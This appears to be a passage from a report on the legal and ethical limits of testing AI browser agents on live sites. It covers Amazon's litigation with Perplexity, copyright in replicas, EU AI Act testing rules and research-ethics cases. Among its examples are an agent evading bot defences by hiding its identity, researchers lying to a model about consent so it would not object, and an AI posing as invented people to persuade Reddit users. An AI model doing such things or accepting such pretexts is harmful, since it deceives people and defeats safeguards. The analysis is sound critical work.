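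The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August because it concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably hadn't violated the CFAA. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's own browser then sends the request to Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The court took this to mean a person and described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

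The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI browser. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the claim that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

The ruling helps testers less than it helps Perplexity. By the court's reasoning, a tester who instructs the agent is, like a user, the one accessing the site. That leaves open whether the tester has authorisation, which the court did not need to decide for Perplexity. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead.

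Cooley warns that developers face more risk when their agents don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Many harnesses run the browser in a remote container, so a company that tests its agent this way can't assume that the ruling protects it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The panel had ruled only on a preliminary order, using the evidence available at that stage, and had said Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

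Amazon took that route on 21 September, when it filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies more on contract law than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case therefore remains open, and its next stage may be more relevant to ordinary live tests, most of which involve terms of service.

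Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, the day before. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

Whether an agent identifies itself also affects its score. A site may block an agent that announces itself, but let it complete the task, in breach of the site's terms, if it pretends to be a person. *RMSWeb*, for example, got past one site's defences by removing the browser's identifying label. If the finished product will identify itself, a test that hides the agent's identity will probably overestimate how often the product succeeds.

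### Copyright and trademarks in replicas

Testing on a replica avoids most questions about access but raises others about copying. US copyright law protects text, photographs, code and original designs, but not ideas or methods of operation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that copyright can protect the look of a program's screens if the design is original, and in 2012 that it doesn't protect what a program does. A replica's builder can therefore let guests choose a date, a time and a party size in the same order as OpenTable does, but needs permission or a copyright exception to copy OpenTable's photographs, reviews or code.

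In the United States, the main exception to copyright is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java code was fair use because it let programmers apply existing skills on a new platform. Builders of replicas can argue that they also copy an interface for a new purpose. This argument is stronger for menus than for photographs, which a builder can usually replace, and stronger for private research tests than for selling access to replicas.

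The EU also protects the investment in a database, so copying a substantial part of a restaurant directory may be unlawful even if no entry is original. EU exceptions for text and data mining allow some copying for analysis, but don't clearly allow anyone to publish a working imitation of a site.

The main question in trademark law is whether people will be confused about who runs a site. A replica on a closed server has no customers to confuse, but one on the public internet with the original's name and logo could look like a phishing site. In December 2025 the *New York Times* reported that United Airlines had sent a takedown notice to Garg's company, AGI, over an imitation of the airline's website.

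REAL's replicas use altered names such as OpenDining and Staynb. This lowers the legal risk, but a model whose training data covered Airbnb may recognise Staynb as a copy and behave differently there. A builder who wants to use the original name should keep the replica off the public internet.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

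Article 60 sets rules for trials of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The category includes systems used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. An agent that books restaurants isn't high-risk, so its developer doesn't need approval under Article 60. An agent that ranks applicants for an employer is high-risk, but one that fills in applications for a job seeker probably isn't, because it doesn't select anyone.

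Article 60 contains these main conditions, with further detail on consent in Article 61:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Approval | The provider submits a testing plan to the national authority. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit decision |
| Registration | The provider registers the test, with special arrangements for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure |
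| Time limit | Six months at most, with a possible extension of six more if the provider notifies the authority and explains why |
| Consent | Participants agree beforehand, after learning the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience |
| Withdrawal | Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data |
| Reversibility | The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
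| Harm | The provider reports serious incidents, reduces the danger or stops the test, and is liable for damage under existing law |

Police tests don't require consent if asking for it would defeat the test. In that case, the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

An agent's actions are harder to reverse than the output of a system that only gives advice. If a recruitment agent ranks an applicant too low, a person can correct the list. If it has already sent a rejection and the applicant has accepted another job, reversing the decision may no longer help. A provider can hold the agent's messages until a person has checked them, but the test then provides less evidence of how the agent performs alone.

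Asking for consent can also change what the test measures, since applicants who know that an AI system will rank them may write their applications differently. Participants' consent doesn't clearly cover bystanders, such as a former employer whom the agent contacts for a reference.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay to the main duties for high-risk systems as the most consequential change. For systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, those duties now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

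The amendments also extend real-world testing to more systems. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that the original Article 60 covered only systems that are high-risk because of their purpose or field of use. The European Commission proposed adding AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the extended provisions apply from 2 August 2026. That is more than a year before the main high-risk duties begin.

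Providers can also test in a *regulatory sandbox*, a legal scheme for trying out AI systems under an authority's supervision. It doesn't isolate software from the internet as a technical sandbox does, and it may include trials with real people. Providers that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the AI Act, but remain liable for harm to others. Running an agent in a technical sandbox doesn't by itself give the provider this protection from fines.

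### Duties to people outside the study

A legal test can still burden people who never agreed to it. The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, applies three ethical principles from medical and behavioural research to research on information technology: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing benefits against harms) and justice (sharing them fairly). It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

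The report also directs researchers to consider everyone a study may affect, whereas university ethics boards often review only research on "human subjects". Under US federal rules, these are living people about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. In a study of a booking agent, a waiter who holds a table for an imaginary guest may not count as a human subject, because the researcher is collecting data about the agent.

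This definition can exclude studies that burden people. For a 2021 study, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities sent emails from invented people to thousands of websites, asking how the sites handled requests under privacy laws. Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project wasn't human-subjects research, but some site owners took the messages for legal threats and worried about them or paid for legal advice. The lead researcher apologised, and the team ended the study. Tests of agents can burden people in similar ways. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each false application, a benchmark that sends 1,000 of them takes up about 83 hours of recruiters' time.

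Deceiving people without their consent can be justified. To measure discrimination in hiring, economists have sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This is defensible because asking employers first would ruin the experiment, each employer loses only a few minutes, and the results matter to the public. The same argument applies to few agent benchmarks, because testers can often answer their question with a replica or a blocked request. Testers who want to involve strangers should first explain why those methods aren't enough.

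### The Facebook and Zurich experiments

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about 0.1 percentage points lower. Critics objected that Facebook had not asked the users for consent.

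The researchers defended the study by saying that users had accepted Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, said that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. It also noted that the US research rules didn't bind Facebook, a private company.

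The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has offered a better defence. She argues that companies constantly change their products without evidence of the effects, and that people object less to a change imposed on everyone than to an experiment that compares it with the alternative. This is a good argument for randomly assigning customers to two versions of a booking agent when the developer has reason to think both are safe. It doesn't justify giving some customers a version that the developer expects to harm them, or hiding from customers that an agent may spend their money.

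From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted over 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model inferred the recipient's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users learned of the experiment only afterwards.

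The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the danger of AI persuasion made the study important enough to justify doing so. They also said that a person had checked each comment for harm before posting. The checks reduced the risk of abusive messages but didn't give readers a choice about taking part. The university's ethics commission had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, though its advice wasn't binding. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

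The argument from importance also depended on the lack of an adequate alternative. The researchers could have recruited people who agreed to debate humans or AI systems without knowing which, then told them afterwards. These participants might have been more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, which would have made the results less applicable to real Reddit discussions. But that is a weak reason to send invented stories of sexual violence to people who believed them.

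The researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so that it wouldn't object. A tester who does this learns little about how the agent would behave if told the truth, and disables a safeguard that might have protected the people receiving its messages.

### What common safeguards leave uncovered

Three published live-testing systems use different safeguards. Chen and colleagues restrict their proxy to authorised tests and agents under the tester's control. Zhao and Cui used invented login details and financial data, and intercepted traffic only on their own equipment. Zhang and colleagues block the request that would complete an order or application.

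| Safeguard | Whom it protects | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Own agents only | Other people whose traffic the tester might have read or changed | The site still receives the agent's requests, and its pages may contain personal data |
| Invented identities | People whose accounts or payment details the tester might have used | Fake accounts may break the site's terms, and staff may spend time on people who don't exist |
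| Blocked final request | Businesses that would have received a false order or application | Earlier steps can create accounts, hold tables or send messages |

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a "task-scoped safety envelope" and don't claim that other browsing is free of side effects. In their check of 153 runs by people, the software blocked the final request every time. But an agent may take a route no person took. It might email the restaurant when the booking form fails, and blocking the form's request wouldn't stop the email.

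Zhao and Cui say that none of their requests to services such as the BBC and Google violated those services' terms or limits. Their system can serve a forged page without contacting the original site, which may be how the BBC demonstration worked. But their other demonstration placed a warning on the real Google page, and they describe forwarding such traffic to the live web, so Google probably received automated requests. A few would do no damage, but the claim about Google's terms would be easier to assess if they had explained how they checked.

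Even together, the three safeguards would not give the tester the site's permission or settle who pays if something goes wrong. An agent can't compensate anyone, so the people and organisations that decided to run it are responsible, even if it acted on a false belief. Before a live test, they should name someone who can stop it, give site owners a way to reach that person, and set aside money for mistakes such as an order that gets past the block. In the 2026 security exercises that reached real systems, outsiders bore the risk of tests they had no part in deciding to run.

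Written permission from the site owner authorises the test, can override the usual terms, and lets the owner exclude actions that would burden staff or customers. Its main disadvantage is that people who expect a test may treat the agent differently, as the IT staff did in the test on the university network. Testers can reduce this effect by agreeing on a period of several weeks without revealing the exact times. For example, a restaurant manager could agree to 20 test bookings over a month, with the testers identifying each one soon afterwards so that the restaurant can release the table.
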